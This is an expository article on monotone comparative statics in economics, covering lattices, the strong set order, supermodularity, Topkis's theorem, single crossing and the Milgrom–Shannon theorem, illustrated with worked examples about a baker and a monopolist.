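# Supermodularity, single crossing and how optimal choices move with a parameter

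## Actions, parameters and ordered choices

Monotone comparative statics is a branch of mathematical economics that studies whether the best choice in an optimisation problem rises, or at least never falls, as some feature of the problem increases. Economists use "comparative statics" for any comparison of solutions before and after a feature changes, and "monotone" narrows the question to the direction in which the solution moves.

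Suppose a baker decides each morning how many loaves to bake, and the number of visitors to town varies from day to day. The baker controls the number of loaves, which is the action x, but not the number of visitors, which is the parameter t. The objective, V(x,t), is the day's profit, which the baker tries to maximize. It takes some work to state the conditions under which the best number of loaves rises with the number of visitors, even though almost anyone would expect it to rise. Two quantities of bread might be equally profitable, so there may be no single best number. And if the bakery also sells cakes, a busy day might shift work from bread to cakes.

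### The calculus answer and its price

Strulovici and Weber (2010) trace comparative statics to work by Hicks in 1939 and Samuelson in 1941. Apart from solving the problem outright, the standard tool of comparative statics for decades was the implicit function theorem, which gives conditions under which an equation in x and t makes x a smooth function of t.

The method takes three lines. Write V_x for the slope of the objective in x, V_xx for the rate at which that slope changes as x rises, and V_xt for the rate at which it changes as t rises. At the top of a smooth hill the slope is zero, so the best action x∗(t) satisfies

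V_x(x∗(t), t) = 0.

This holds at every t, so both sides have the same derivative in t:

V_xx · x∗′(t) + V_xt = 0, and therefore x∗′(t) = −V_xt / V_xx.

If V_xx is negative, the best action x rises with t exactly when V_xt is positive, that is, when a higher t raises the marginal value of x.

Sarver (2023), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, lists four assumptions behind the formula. A best action must exist for every t, and it must lie in the interior of the allowed range, not at its edge. The objective must be twice continuously differentiable, and it must be strictly concave in x (V_xx below zero everywhere), which rules out a second peak. Ordinary problems often violate these assumptions. A baker who does best by staying shut is at the edge of the range, and a haulier must choose a whole number of lorries, so the objective has no derivative in x.

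Sarver's main example is a monopolist who sells x units at the price P(x) that the market will bear for that quantity. Total cost is C(x,t), where a higher t means, say, better machinery and so a lower marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. Profit is P(x)x − C(x,t), and V_xt works out as −C_xt, which is positive or zero because marginal cost falls with t. Output ought to rise. But the formula also needs

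V_xx = P″(x)x + 2P′(x) − C_xx < 0,

and two of those three terms are about demand. A falling and concave demand curve, together with strictly convex costs, would be enough. Sarver finds the falling curve plausible and the concave one much less realistic. The requirement is also odd on its face, since V_xt has no demand term in it at all.

The best choice can jump when a parameter changes slightly. Suppose a monopolist faces ten buyers who will each pay up to 10 for one unit, and thirty more who will each pay up to 4. It can sell 10 units at a price of 10, for revenue of 100, or 40 units at a price of 4, for revenue of 160. As long as the cost per unit, c, is below 4, every other output earns less than one of these two, so the monopolist only needs to compare profits of 100 − 10c and 160 − 40c. When c is 3, selling 10 units is more profitable, by 70 to 40. When c is 1, selling 40 units is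 more profitable, by 120 to 90. When c is 2, both earn 80. Profit as a function of output has two peaks with a dip between them, and the best output jumps from one peak to the other as c passes 2, so x∗′(t) does not exist there.

Sarver concludes, with no restriction on demand, that output rises as the unit cost c falls. Moving from any output x to a larger x′ changes profit by the difference in revenue minus c(x′ − x). The revenue difference does not depend on c, and c(x′ − x) shrinks as c falls, so the larger output becomes more profitable relative to the smaller one.

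The formula can give the wrong sign if applied carelessly. In a smooth version of the same market, the slope V_x is also zero at the bottom of the dip, a local minimum that no profit-maximiser chooses. V_xx is positive there, so the formula gives a negative x∗′, wrongly implying that cheaper production reduces output.

Start-up costs raise a similar difficulty. If the firm pays a fixed cost only when it produces something, total cost jumps when output rises above zero. Sarver's result also covers this case. If the fixed cost and the marginal cost both fall as t rises, output rises. According to the economist Amir, modellers often impose smoothness, interiority and concavity only to make the classical method work.

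### Higher and lower when there are several things to choose

Without derivatives, we can only compare higher actions with lower ones, so we need to define "higher" precisely. For numbers, it has its ordinary meaning. For pairs, such as 40 loaves and 10 cakes, one pair is usually called higher than another if it is at least as large in both components and larger in at least one. So (50,10) is higher than (40,10), but neither (40,10) nor (30,20) is higher than the other.

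A ranking of this kind is a partial order. Every element ranks at least as high as itself, two different elements cannot each rank at least as high as the other, and if a ranks at least as high as b and b at least as high as c, then a ranks at least as high as c. The order is called partial because some pairs may be unranked. If every pair is ranked, as with numbers, the set is a chain.

On a graph with loaves on the horizontal axis and cakes on the vertical axis, (40,10) and (30,20) are the lower-right and upper-left corners of a rectangle. The lower-left corner, (30,10), is their meet, the highest point below both. The upper-right corner, (40,20), is their join, the lowest point above both. In general, the meet takes the smaller number in each component and the join takes the larger.

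A lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements have a meet and a join inside the set. A filled-in rectangle and a rectangular grid of dots are both lattices. *The complementarity foundations of industrial organization* (Calciano, 2011) gives the circle as an example of a set that is not a lattice, because no point on the circle lies below both its leftmost point and its lowest point. The set of plans open to a baker whose oven holds 50 items is not a lattice either. The plans (40,10) and (30,20) both fit, but (40,20), which would be their join, needs room for 60. Household budgets have the same triangular shape, which limits what the basic theory can handle directly.

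A sublattice is a subset of a lattice that contains the meet and join of any two of its members, both taken in the larger lattice. The points (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (2,2) form a lattice by themselves, with (2,2) as the join of (1,0) and (0,1) because it is the only one of the four above both. They are not a sublattice of the plane, because the join of those two points there is (1,1).

### Ranking one set of best actions above another

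When unit cost is 2, the monopolist has two best outputs, 10 and 40. To say that "the best output rises" from there, we need a rule for ranking one set of outputs above another. Requiring every output in the later set to be at least as large as every output in the earlier one is too strict, because even an unchanged set can fail. If the set is {10, 40} both before and after a parameter changes, the old 40 is larger than the new 10.

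The usual rule is the strong set order. Set B is above set A if, for any a in A and any b in B, the meet of a and b is in A and their join is in B. For numbers, this means that the smaller of the two is in A and the larger is in B. This holds automatically unless a is larger than b, in which case both numbers must belong to both sets.

So {2, 3, 4} is above {1, 2, 3}. The only number in the lower set that is larger than a number in the upper set is 3, which is larger than 2, and both sets contain both numbers. But {2, 4} is not above {1, 3}, even though it has the larger maximum and the larger minimum, because 3 from the lower set is larger than 2 from the upper one and the lower set does not contain 2. Among the monopolist's sets of best outputs, {40} is above {10, 40}, which is above {10}.

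If B is above A in this order, the greatest and least elements of B are at least as large as those of A. Let a be the greatest element of A and b the greatest element of B. The larger of the two must be in B, where nothing exceeds b, so b is at least as large as a. The same argument, reversed, applies to the least elements. "The best action rises" usually means this: the greatest and the least best actions both rise or stay the same. Someone who breaks ties arbitrarily could still pick 40 before an irrelevant change and 10 after it.

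When actions have several components, the set of best actions may have no greatest or least element. For example, if (1,0) and (0,1) are the only best actions, neither is the greatest. A nonempty finite sublattice always has a greatest and a least element, and a set is above itself in the strong set order exactly when it is a sublattice. Sarver also counts the empty set as both above and below every other set, a convenient convention that keeps the direction of change separate from whether a best action exists.

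*The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) prefers a weaker ranking to the strong set order. For every member of the lower set, the upper set must contain one at least as high, and for every member of the upper set, the lower set must contain one at least as low. This ranking puts {2, 4} above {1, 3}, which the strong set order does not. The paper attributes the strong order's popularity to the clean necessity results it yields rather than to any natural meaning in its extra strength, which seems fair. The two rankings agree when there is a single best action both before and after the change.

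### Sizes and signs

If the baker's accountant reports the logarithm of profit instead of profit, the best number of loaves stays the same, because a plan with higher profit also has a higher logarithm of profit. The same is true of any strictly increasing rescaling of the objective. The rescaling may differ from one value of t to another, as when the accountant divides total profit by the number of visitors, but it must not depend on x. Profit per loaf, for example, is a different objective and usually has a different maximum.

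An ordinal property of the objective is one that survives all such rescalings. It depends only on which of two actions is better at each t, while a cardinal property depends on how much better it is. For example, "the large batch is better than the small one on busy days" is ordinal, and "the large batch's advantage grows with the number of visitors" is cardinal.

Suppose the baker earns 1 from a small batch and 2 from a large batch on a quiet day, and 10 and 12 on a busy day. The gain from choosing the large batch rises from 1 to 2, but if earnings are measured in natural logarithms, it falls from about 0.69 to about 0.18. The large batch is best on both days and on both scales, so the change of scale removes the rising gain, a cardinal property, without changing the baker's choices. Whether the best action rises with t is an ordinal question, so a cardinal condition can guarantee the rise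 but is stronger than necessary.

### Two theories, both on lattices

Strulovici and Weber date the newer, order-based methods to work by Topkis in 1968. Topkis (1978), in *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice*, gave general conditions under which optimal solutions rise with a parameter that affects both the objective and the constraints. A submodular function is a supermodular one with its sign reversed, so minimising the first is the same as maximising the second. Topkis's conditions are cardinal, whereas Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, gave ordinal conditions that are necessary as well as sufficient. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on “Monotone Comparative Statics”*, relax these conditions for comparisons between just two situations, such as a tax and a subsidy.

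Amir and Rietzke also point out that each of the two theories requires one kind of complementarity between the action and the parameter, and another among the components of the action.

| | Between action and parameter | Among components of the action |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal (Topkis) | Increasing differences: the gain from a higher action never falls as t rises | Supermodularity |
| Ordinal (Milgrom and Shannon) | Single crossing: a higher action that is better at a low t stays better at every higher t | Quasisupermodularity |

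Milgrom and Shannon's theorem, like Topkis's, takes its actions from a lattice and ranks sets of best actions by the strong set order. The contrast economists sometimes draw between "single crossing" and "the lattice approach" is therefore misleading. The theorems differ, as the rows of the table show, in that Topkis's places conditions on the sizes of payoff differences and Milgrom and Shannon's on their signs.

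When the choice is a single number, every objective satisfies both conditions in the right-hand column, because the meet and join of two numbers are the smaller and the larger of them. Calciano proves the one-component results using only minima and maxima, and remarks that lattices "do not have much to do with complementarity".

The column matters once the baker also makes cakes. More visitors may make extra loaves and extra cakes more worthwhile, which Amir and Rietzke call the direct effect of the parameter. But if the same people make both, they get tired, and each extra cake makes the next loaf harder to make. This indirect effect, from one component of the action to another, can outweigh the direct effect, so that the baker makes fewer loaves when there are more visitors.

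## Supermodularity and what it implies for optimal choices

Suppose the baker can bake either 40 loaves or 60. Each visitor buys one loaf for 3, a loaf costs 1 to bake, and unsold loaves are worthless. A quiet day brings 45 visitors and a busy day brings 70. Profits are:

| | Quiet day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|
| 40 loaves | 80 | 80 |
| 60 loaves | 75 | 120 |
| Gain from the larger batch | −5 | 40 |

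The gain from the larger batch is higher on the busy day. An objective V has increasing differences if the gain from a higher action never falls as the parameter rises. In symbols, for all actions x′ > x and all parameters t′ > t,

V(x′,t′) − V(x,t′) ≥ V(x′,t) − V(x,t).

The baker's profit passes this test for batches of every size. With x loaves and t visitors, profit is 3·min(x,t) − x. Baking a larger batch x′ instead of x adds x′ − x to the cost whatever t is, and the number of extra loaves sold, min(x′,t) − min(x,t), never falls as t rises.

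Economists read the inequality as complementarity between x and t. Calciano derives it from Samuelson's account of tea and lemon, which are complements if having more of both brings at least as much benefit as the two separate increases added together. In the table, a larger batch alone changes profit by −5, extra visitors alone change it by 0, and the two together raise it by 40. The same inequality can be rearranged as

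V(x′,t′) + V(x,t) ≥ V(x′,t) + V(x,t′),

which here is 200 ≥ 155. This is supermodularity for one action and one parameter.

Complementarity in this sense depends on how t changes the return to x, and a higher t can raise profit at every x while lowering that return. Suppose visitors fill the bakery's café and leave the staff little time to sell bread, so that busy-day profits are 150 with 40 loaves and 120 with 60. Both batches now earn more on a busy day than on a quiet one, but the gain from baking the larger batch falls from −5 on a quiet day to −30 on a busy day.

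### Topkis's theorem for a single action

If x is a number and V has increasing differences, the set of best actions rises with t in the strong set order. To prove this, take any t′ > t, any action a that is best at t, and any action b that is best at t′. If a is no larger than b, there is nothing to prove. If a is larger than b, then

0 ≤ V(a,t) − V(b,t), because a is best at t,

≤ V(a,t′) − V(b,t′), because V has increasing differences and a > b,

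≤ 0, because b is best at t′.

Because the chain of inequalities starts and ends at zero, every term in it is zero. So a and b tie at t, which means b is also a best action there, and they tie at t′, which means a is also a best action there. This satisfies the strong set order, which requires that whenever an old best action is larger than a new one, both belong to both sets.

The proof uses only the values of V at four points, so V can have kinks, jumps and several peaks, the actions can be whole numbers, and the best action can lie at the edge of the range. The proof doesn't require V to be concave or continuous, though continuity can help to show separately that a best action exists.

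Some parameters lower the optimal action as they rise, and the same result applies to them once their sign is reversed. The lecture notes *Lecture 5* consider a firm that hires z hours of labour at a wage w, produces f(z) units and sells them at the price P(f(z)) given by the demand curve. Its profit is P(f(z))f(z) − wz. A rise in w lowers the gain from extra hours, so profit has increasing differences in z and −w. Hours therefore fall or stay the same as the wage rises, whatever the shapes of the demand curve and the production function.

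### When the action has several components

With several components, the definition of increasing differences stays the same, except that x′ > x now means a higher list of numbers. The theorem, however, fails. Sarver gives the counterexample

V = 3tx + (2+t)y − (x+y)² − x² − y²,

where the decision maker chooses both x and y. The parameter enters only through t(3x + y), so the gain from moving to any higher pair grows with t. Setting the slopes in x and y to zero gives

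4x + 2y = 3t and 2x + 4y = 2 + t,

and therefore x = (5t − 2)/6 and y = (4 − t)/6. As t goes from 1 to 2, x rises from 1/2 to 4/3, but y falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

The culprit is the term −(x+y)², which makes x and y substitutes: more of one lowers the return to the other. Sarver imagines two managers with the same objective, one choosing x and the other y, who each respond to the other's previous choice. When t rises from 1 to 2, their choices are:

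| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Old optimum | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| First response | 1.250 | 0.750 |
| Second response | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| Third response | 1.313 | 0.438 |
| Limit | 1.333 | 0.333 |

Both managers first raise their choices because the rise in t has made each activity more worthwhile. Each then cuts back because the other has expanded. The adjustments continue to alternate in direction, and the return to x grows three times as fast with t as the return to y does, so y ends up lower than it began.

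In this example, increasing differences still guarantees that z = 3x + y rises with t. For any given z, the best choice of x and y does not depend on t, so the problem reduces to choosing the single number z to maximise tz plus a term without t, and the one-number theorem applies. The optimal z rises from 2 to 13/3.

Sarver uses the same device for a firm that makes one product from many inputs. If C(q) is the lowest cost of producing q units and p is the price, profit is pq − C(q), and the best output rises with p even if the inputs are not complements. But this argument does not show whether the firm uses more of any particular input.

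### Supermodularity and the general theorem

To make every component rise, we need a condition on how the components affect one another. V is supermodular in the action if, at each t and for any two actions a and b,

V(a∨b,t) + V(a∧b,t) ≥ V(a,t) + V(b,t),

where a∨b is the join and a∧b the meet. Moving two terms across gives an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

V(a∨b,t) − V(b,t) ≥ V(a,t) − V(a∧b,t).

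Let a be 40 loaves and 10 cakes, and let b be 30 loaves and 20 cakes. The left-hand side is the gain from ten extra loaves when the baker makes 20 cakes, and the right-hand side is the gain when the baker makes 10. Supermodularity requires the first gain to be at least as large as the second, so the components must be complements.

Sarver's counterexample fails the supermodularity test at (1,0) and (0,1). The other terms cancel in the comparison, leaving only −(x+y)². This term is −1 at each of the two points, for a total of −2, but it is −4 at their join and 0 at their meet, for a lower total of −4.

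Topkis's theorem for several components has two conditions. If the available actions form a lattice, V is supermodular in the action and V has increasing differences in the action and t, then the set of best actions rises with t in the strong set order. Again take t′ > t, a best at t and b best at t′. Then

0 ≤ V(a,t) − V(a∧b,t), because a is best at t,

≤ V(a∨b,t) − V(b,t), by supermodularity,

≤ V(a∨b,t′) − V(b,t′), by increasing differences, since a∨b is at least as high as b,

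≤ 0, because b is best at t′.

Every difference is again zero, so the meet a∧b is a best action at t and the join a∨b is a best action at t′, as the strong set order requires. The actions must form a lattice because the first and last lines rely on the meet and the join being available.

Topkis also let the set of available actions change with t. The same four lines cover that case if the set rises in the strong set order, because the meet is then available at t and the join at t′. For example, a baker's set of available actions rises in this order if suppliers raise the daily limits on flour for bread and on sugar for cakes, and the two limits are independent.

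The theorem also applies where there is nothing to differentiate. *Lecture 5* works with lists of numbers, but an action can equally be a set. *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2026) considers an agent who chooses a set of tasks X, bears the cost c(X), and receives a share t of the reward f(X). One set is higher than another if it contains the other, so joins are unions and meets are intersections. When the share rises from t to t′, the advantage of a larger set Y over a smaller set X grows by

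(t′ − t)(f(Y) − f(X)),

which cannot be negative if extra tasks never reduce the reward. If the agent's payoff is also supermodular in the set of tasks, the greatest best set grows with the share.

Suppose two tasks each cost the agent 2, and the reward is 0 with neither, 3 with one and 10 with both. The agent does neither task when its share of the reward is below 0.4 and both when its share is above 0.4, and doing only one is never best.

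### Supermodularity at one point in between

The second line of the proof uses supermodularity only at t. We could apply increasing differences first and supermodularity second, in which case we would need it only at t′. Or we could pass through a third objective, W, that lies between the other two in the sense that the gain from any higher action is at least as large under W as at t, and at least as large at t′ as under W. Then

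V(a,t) − V(a∧b,t) ≤ W(a) − W(a∧b) ≤ W(a∨b) − W(b) ≤ V(a∨b,t′) − V(b,t′),

and only W has to be supermodular. This is the cardinal version of the idea behind Amir and Rietzke's result on comparisons between two situations.

They use it to compare a monopolist that sells several goods with a planner who maximises social welfare. The monopolist produces less of each good, in the sense of the strong set order, under two conditions. First, selling more of any good must not increase the revenue from the units the monopolist already sells, so that extra output is worth no more to the monopolist than to the planner. Second, the planner's objective must be supermodular. The monopolist's profit need not be supermodular, because the planner's objective can serve as W.

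### Direct effects and feedback

Increasing differences makes the effect of t on each component positive or zero when the other components stay fixed, and supermodularity makes the feedback among the components reinforce that effect. Replacing −(x+y)² in Sarver's example with −(x−y)², which penalizes differences between x and y, makes the components complements. The solution is then x = (7t + 2)/6 and y = (5t + 4)/6. At t = 1, both are 3/2. If t rises to 2 while x stays at 3/2, the best y is 7/4. If x can adjust too, y rises further, to 7/3, and x rises to 8/3.

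*Lecture 5* describes the same feedback in a firm that uses labour and capital, each of which makes the other more productive. When the wage rises, the firm hires less labour. That makes capital less productive, so the firm uses less capital, which makes labour less productive, and so on. This story is only an aid to intuition. The four-line proof compares the two optima directly, so it does not require the adjustments to converge.

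If capital takes longer to adjust than labour, the direct effect is the firm's short-run response, and the total effect is its long-run response. According to the Le Chatelier principle, the long-run response is larger. Wolitzky's *Lectures 6—7* shows that the principle can fail. A firm can produce 10 dollars' worth of output with either two units of labour, or one unit of labour and one of capital. Labour costs 2 dollars a unit and capital costs 3, so the firm uses two units of labour. Then the price of labour rises to 6. In the short run the firm has no capital and would lose money by producing, so it shuts down. In the long run it can produce with one unit of each, at a cost of 9. Its use of labour falls from 2 to 0 and then rises to 1.

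In this example, capital makes the first unit of labour more useful but the second unnecessary, so supermodularity fails. When supermodularity holds, the principle follows from Topkis's theorem, with capital as a parameter of the labour decision. If cheaper labour leads the firm to acquire more capital, and more capital raises the return to labour, the firm then increases labour further. Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2022), in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, extend the principle to short-run adjustments that are costly instead of impossible. Their result requires only the ordinal versions of the complementarity conditions and a mild monotonicity condition on the costs.

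The prediction can still hold when the choice variables are substitutes. Wolitzky's version of the principle also covers labour and capital that are substitutes at every level of use. If we reverse the order on capital, so that "higher" means less of it, the two become complements, and a fall in the wage raises labour and lowers capital. This works because the wage directly affects only the return to labour. In Sarver's counterexample, t raises the returns to both x and y, so reversing the order on y would violate increasing differences. Reversals also fail when three components are all substitutes for one another, because at least two of them would always be ordered the same way and remain substitutes.

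### Several parameters

The parameter can also have several components, such as the number of visitors and the price of bread. The theorem requires each component of the parameter to be complementary to each component of the action, but the parameter's components need not be complementary to one another. If we subtract 100·t₁t₂ from the objective, where t₁ and t₂ are two parameters, the return to t₁ falls steeply as t₂ rises. The subtracted term is the same for every action, so it cancels from every difference in the proof and doesn't change the optimal choices. Sarver explains that the decision maker controls only the action, so how anyone would like to adjust one parameter in response to another is irrelevant.

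Lecturers sometimes state the theorem with a stronger assumption than it needs. Yildiz (2024), in *Supermodularity*, assumes that the objective is supermodular in the action and the parameter jointly, which also makes the parameters complementary to one another. This single condition is convenient, but it rules out objectives like the one above and requires the parameters to form a lattice. The four-line proof uses only the fact that t′ is higher than t, so the parameters can come from any partially ordered set, including a family of probability distributions ranked by how much weight they put on high outcomes.

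### Size, ties and strict increases

Topkis's theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. If V = tx − kx²/2, where k is a positive constant, the gain from a higher x grows with t at the same rate whatever k is. But the best action is t/k, so raising t by one unit raises the best action by 1/k, which can be any positive number. To find the size of the change, we need the curvature of V in x, which the theorem makes no assumptions about.

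The theorem also allows someone who breaks ties arbitrarily to choose a lower action at a higher t. This cannot happen under strictly increasing differences, which require the gain from moving to any higher action to rise strictly with t. The middle inequality in the proof for a single action then becomes strict, so if a were larger than b, the chain would imply 0 < 0. Every best action at t′ is therefore at least as large as every best action at t.

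The same change also works when the choice has several components. If a were not below or equal to b, their join would be strictly higher than b, and the inequality in the third line of the general proof would be strict. Supermodularity itself need only hold weakly. For the ordinal theory, *Weak and strong monotone comparative statics* (1995) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for ruling out a decreasing selection, and weaker conditions that guarantee only that some selection is increasing.

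Even strictly increasing differences do not guarantee that the best action strictly rises with the parameter. *Lecture 5* gives an example with a kink. Let the objective V be tx when x is zero or negative and (t − 3)x when x is positive, and let t be 1 or 2. The gain from raising x is strictly larger when t is 2 than when t is 1. But V rises in x below zero and falls above it for both values of t, so the best choice is always x = 0.

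Edlin and Shannon (1998), in *Strict Monotonicity in Comparative Statics*, used first-order conditions to show when best actions strictly increase with t. In the simplest version, V is differentiable in x, its slope V_x strictly rises with t at every x, and a is a best action at t in the interior of the range. Since a is an interior optimum, V_x(a,t) = 0. At a higher t′ the slope at a is positive, so some slightly larger action is better than a, and a is no longer best. A strictly rising slope also implies strictly increasing differences, so no best action at t′ is smaller than a. Every best action at t′ is therefore strictly larger than a. The result does not extend to an action at the upper end of the range, because no larger action is available.

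The result can fail without the condition on the slope. Wolitzky states it for objectives that are continuously differentiable in x and have strictly increasing differences, but these assumptions are slightly too weak. A counterexample is V = tx³ − x², for x between −1 and 1 and t between 0 and 1/2. V is smooth, and the gain from raising x strictly rises with t. But V equals x²(tx − 1), which is negative unless x is zero, so the best action is 0 at every t. The argument from first-order conditions fails here because the slope at x = 0 is zero for every t.

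Baldenius and Reichelstein (2000) apply the strict result to a monopolist whose buyers all become willing to pay an extra amount Δ per unit. If the monopolist chooses quantity q at a constant unit cost c, its profit is (P(q) + Δ − c)q, whose slope in q rises one for one with Δ. Quantity therefore strictly rises, provided it was positive to begin with. Since the price is P(q) + Δ and P(q) falls as q rises, the price must increase by less than Δ. To show that the price does increase, Baldenius and Reichelstein impose a condition on the curvature of demand that gives profit strictly increasing differences in the price and Δ. Together, the quantity and price results imply that the price change lies between 0 and Δ.

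## Single crossing and the Milgrom–Shannon theorem

Whether Topkis's theorem applies to a problem can depend on the units of the objective. Sarver gives the example of a firm that pays c for each unit and sells p^(−α) units at the price p. The parameter α is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one per cent. Profit is (p − c)p^(−α). If c is 1, raising the price from 2 to 3 has these effects:

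| α | Change in profit | Change in the logarithm of profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.028 | −0.12 |
| 3 | −0.051 | −0.52 |
| 4 | −0.038 | −0.93 |

The change in profit from a higher price falls and then rises as α increases, so profit has increasing differences neither in p and α nor in p and −α. The logarithm of profit is log(p − c) − α log p, and its gain from a higher price falls steadily as α rises. Topkis's theorem therefore applies to the logarithm, and the best price falls or stays the same as demand becomes more elastic. The conclusion also holds for profit, even though profit doesn't meet the theorem's condition.

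The changes in the table differ in size between profit and its logarithm, but they have the same signs. Milgrom and Shannon's theorem uses only the signs.

### Single crossing

An objective V satisfies single crossing in (x;t) if, for all actions x′ > x and all parameters t′ > t,

V(x′,t) ≥ V(x,t) implies V(x′,t′) ≥ V(x,t′), and

V(x′,t) > V(x,t) implies V(x′,t′) > V(x,t′).

The first line is the weak half of the condition and the second is the strict half. Together they mean that the sign of the gain V(x′,t) − V(x,t), counted as −1, 0 or 1, never falls as t rises. The gain therefore crosses zero at most once, and from below. It may equal zero over a range of t, and once positive it can rise or fall but must stay positive. Gains of −5, 40 and 3 at successive values of t satisfy single crossing but not increasing differences. The notation (x;t) means that we hold a pair of actions fixed and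 vary t; exchanging the roles of x and t gives a different condition.

Increasing differences implies single crossing, because a gain that never falls as t rises cannot drop from positive to zero or from zero to negative. Rescaling V at each t does not change the sign of any gain, so single crossing is an ordinal property. To prove single crossing, it is therefore enough to find one rescaling of V that has increasing differences, such as the logarithm in Sarver's example (with −α as the parameter).

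When actions can tie, both halves of the condition are needed. Suppose a baker can bake 40 loaves or 60. If 60 is strictly better on a quiet day and the two tie on a busy day, the weak half holds but the strict half fails. The set of best actions goes from {60} to {40, 60}, which is not a rise in the strong set order because 40 is missing from the first set. If the two tie on a quiet day and 40 is strictly better on a busy day, the strict half holds but the weak half fails, and the set falls from {40, 60} to {40}.

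### The proof for a single action

If x is a number and V satisfies single crossing, the set of best actions rises with t in the strong set order. Take t′ > t, an action a that is best at t and an action b that is best at t′. As in the proof of Topkis's theorem, only the case a > b needs an argument. Since a is best at t,

V(a,t) ≥ V(b,t), and so V(a,t′) ≥ V(b,t′) by the weak half.

At t′, then, a does at least as well as b, which is best there, so a is best there too. Now suppose b were not best at t. Then

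V(a,t) > V(b,t), and so V(a,t′) > V(b,t′) by the strict half,

which contradicts the choice of b. So b is best at t, and both actions belong to both sets.

The weak half of single crossing puts the larger action in the upper set, and the strict half puts the smaller action in the lower set. Kukushkin (2009), in *Another characterization of quasisupermodularity*, shows that if we consider choices from every chain of actions, each half is equivalent to the corresponding half of the strong set order.

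By changing how the condition treats ties, we can get a weaker or a stronger conclusion. This is the subject of Shannon's *Weak and strong monotone comparative statics*, and for a single-number action the variants are:

| Version of single crossing | What happens to the gain from a higher action as t rises | What follows for the best actions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | A positive gain never becomes negative | Some way of breaking ties gives choices that never fall |
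| Standard | The sign of the gain never falls | The set of best actions rises in the strong set order |
| Strict | A zero or positive gain is positive at every higher t | Every way of breaking ties gives choices that never fall |

The baker who strictly prefers 60 loaves on a quiet day and is indifferent between 40 and 60 on a busy day satisfies only the weak version. Always baking 60 is optimal, and that choice never falls as the town gets busier, but switching to 40 on a busy day is also optimal. The difference matters little for most applied questions, because all three versions give the same prediction when there is a single best action at each t.

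### Quasisupermodularity and the general theorem

With several components, single crossing is not enough, just as increasing differences was not. Kukushkin gives an example with only four actions. We can think of it as a baker deciding whether to make bread and whether to make cakes, with these payoffs:

| | Neither | Cakes only | Bread only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low t | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
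| High t | 0 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The gain from every move to a higher action is strictly larger at the high t. For example, adding bread to cakes changes the payoff by −4 at the low t and by −1 at the high t. Yet the best action changes from cakes only to bread only, so the baker stops making cakes. At both values of t, bread is worth making alone but not alongside cakes.

Quasisupermodularity rules this out. It requires that, at each t and for any two actions a and b,

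V(a,t) ≥ V(a∧b,t) implies V(a∨b,t) ≥ V(b,t),

and that the same implication holds with strict inequalities on both sides. If ten extra loaves are worth baking when the baker makes 10 cakes, they must still be worth baking when the baker makes 20. Quasisupermodularity is thus single crossing within the action, with the number of cakes as the parameter of the decision about loaves. When the action is a single number, the condition holds automatically.

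Every supermodular function is quasisupermodular, but many quasisupermodular functions are not supermodular. Any strictly increasing function of x is quasisupermodular, because raising any component of x increases its value. The best choice from a rectangle of possible plans is then its top corner. One example is the square root of the total number of loaves and cakes, even though each extra item adds less than the one before, which makes loaves and cakes substitutes in the cardinal sense. Subtracting a constant charge per item can destroy quasisupermodularity. With at most one loaf and one cake, a charge of 0.5 per item makes either one worth 0.5 alone but the two together worth only about 0.41, so the property fails.

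The Milgrom–Shannon theorem applies even when the feasible set changes along with the parameter. Suppose V is quasisupermodular in x and satisfies single crossing in (x;t). Let t′ be at least as high as t, and let the feasible set S′ be above S in the strong set order. Then the set of best actions in S′ at t′ is also above the set of best actions in S at t.

To prove this, take a best in S at t and b best in S′ at t′. The meet a∧b is in S and the join a∨b is in S′, by the definition of the strong set order. Then

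V(a,t) ≥ V(a∧b,t), because a is best in S at t;

V(a∨b,t) ≥ V(b,t), by quasisupermodularity;

V(a∨b,t′) ≥ V(b,t′), by single crossing, since a∨b is at least as high as b.

So a∨b is best in S′ at t′. If a∧b were not best in S at t, the first inequality would be strict. The strict parts of the two conditions would then make the other two inequalities strict, and b would not be best in S′ at t′, a contradiction. Therefore a∧b is best in S at t, which completes the proof.

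This proof needs only the signs of the differences, because each line follows from the one before. In Topkis's proof, by contrast, each difference was at least as large as the last.

The theorem also applies when neither t nor the feasible set S changes. A sublattice S is above itself, so the set of best actions in S is also above itself and is therefore a sublattice. For example, (1,0) and (0,1) can't be the only best actions in a feasible lattice, because (0,0) and (1,1) would have to be equally good. Sarver adds that if the feasible lattice is closed and bounded and V is continuous in x, then a greatest and a least best action exist, and both rise with t.

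### What the theorem's "only if" covers

Milgrom and Shannon also proved the converse. If the set of best actions rises whenever the parameter rises, the feasible set rises, or both, then V must be quasisupermodular and satisfy single crossing. Economists sometimes overstate this by saying that the two conditions are necessary for monotone choice. Kukushkin recommends reading the theorem as two independent statements, and Sarver's notes prove the necessity of each condition separately.

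Single crossing is necessary if the best action must rise with t for every feasible set, including sets with only two elements. Suppose x and x′ are the only feasible actions, with x′ > x, and let t′ > t. For the weak half, if x′ is at least as good as x at t, it is a best action there, so the strong set order makes it a best action at t′ too. For the strict half, suppose x′ is strictly better than x at t, so that x is not a best action there. If x were a best action at t′, the strong set order would make it one at t as well, which is a contradiction, so x′ is also strictly better at t′.

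Quasisupermodularity is necessary for a different reason, which depends not on t but on the requirement that choices rise when the feasible set does. Fix t and take any two actions a and b. The set {b, a∨b} is above the set {a∧b, a} in the strong set order. If a is at least as good as a∧b, it is a best action in the lower set. Its join with either member of the upper set is a∨b, so a∨b must be a best action in the upper set and hence at least as good as b. If a is strictly better than a∧b, then b can't be a best action in the upper set, since a∧b would then have to be a best action in the lower one. So a∨b is strictly better than b.

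How much these results matter depends on what the modeller knows about the constraints. No condition weaker than single crossing guarantees a prediction that holds for every feasible set. With one known feasible set, however, the best action can rise even if both conditions fail. For example, a baker who can bake any number of loaves up to 100 never has to choose between exactly 40 and exactly 60, so how those two options compare need not affect the best choice.

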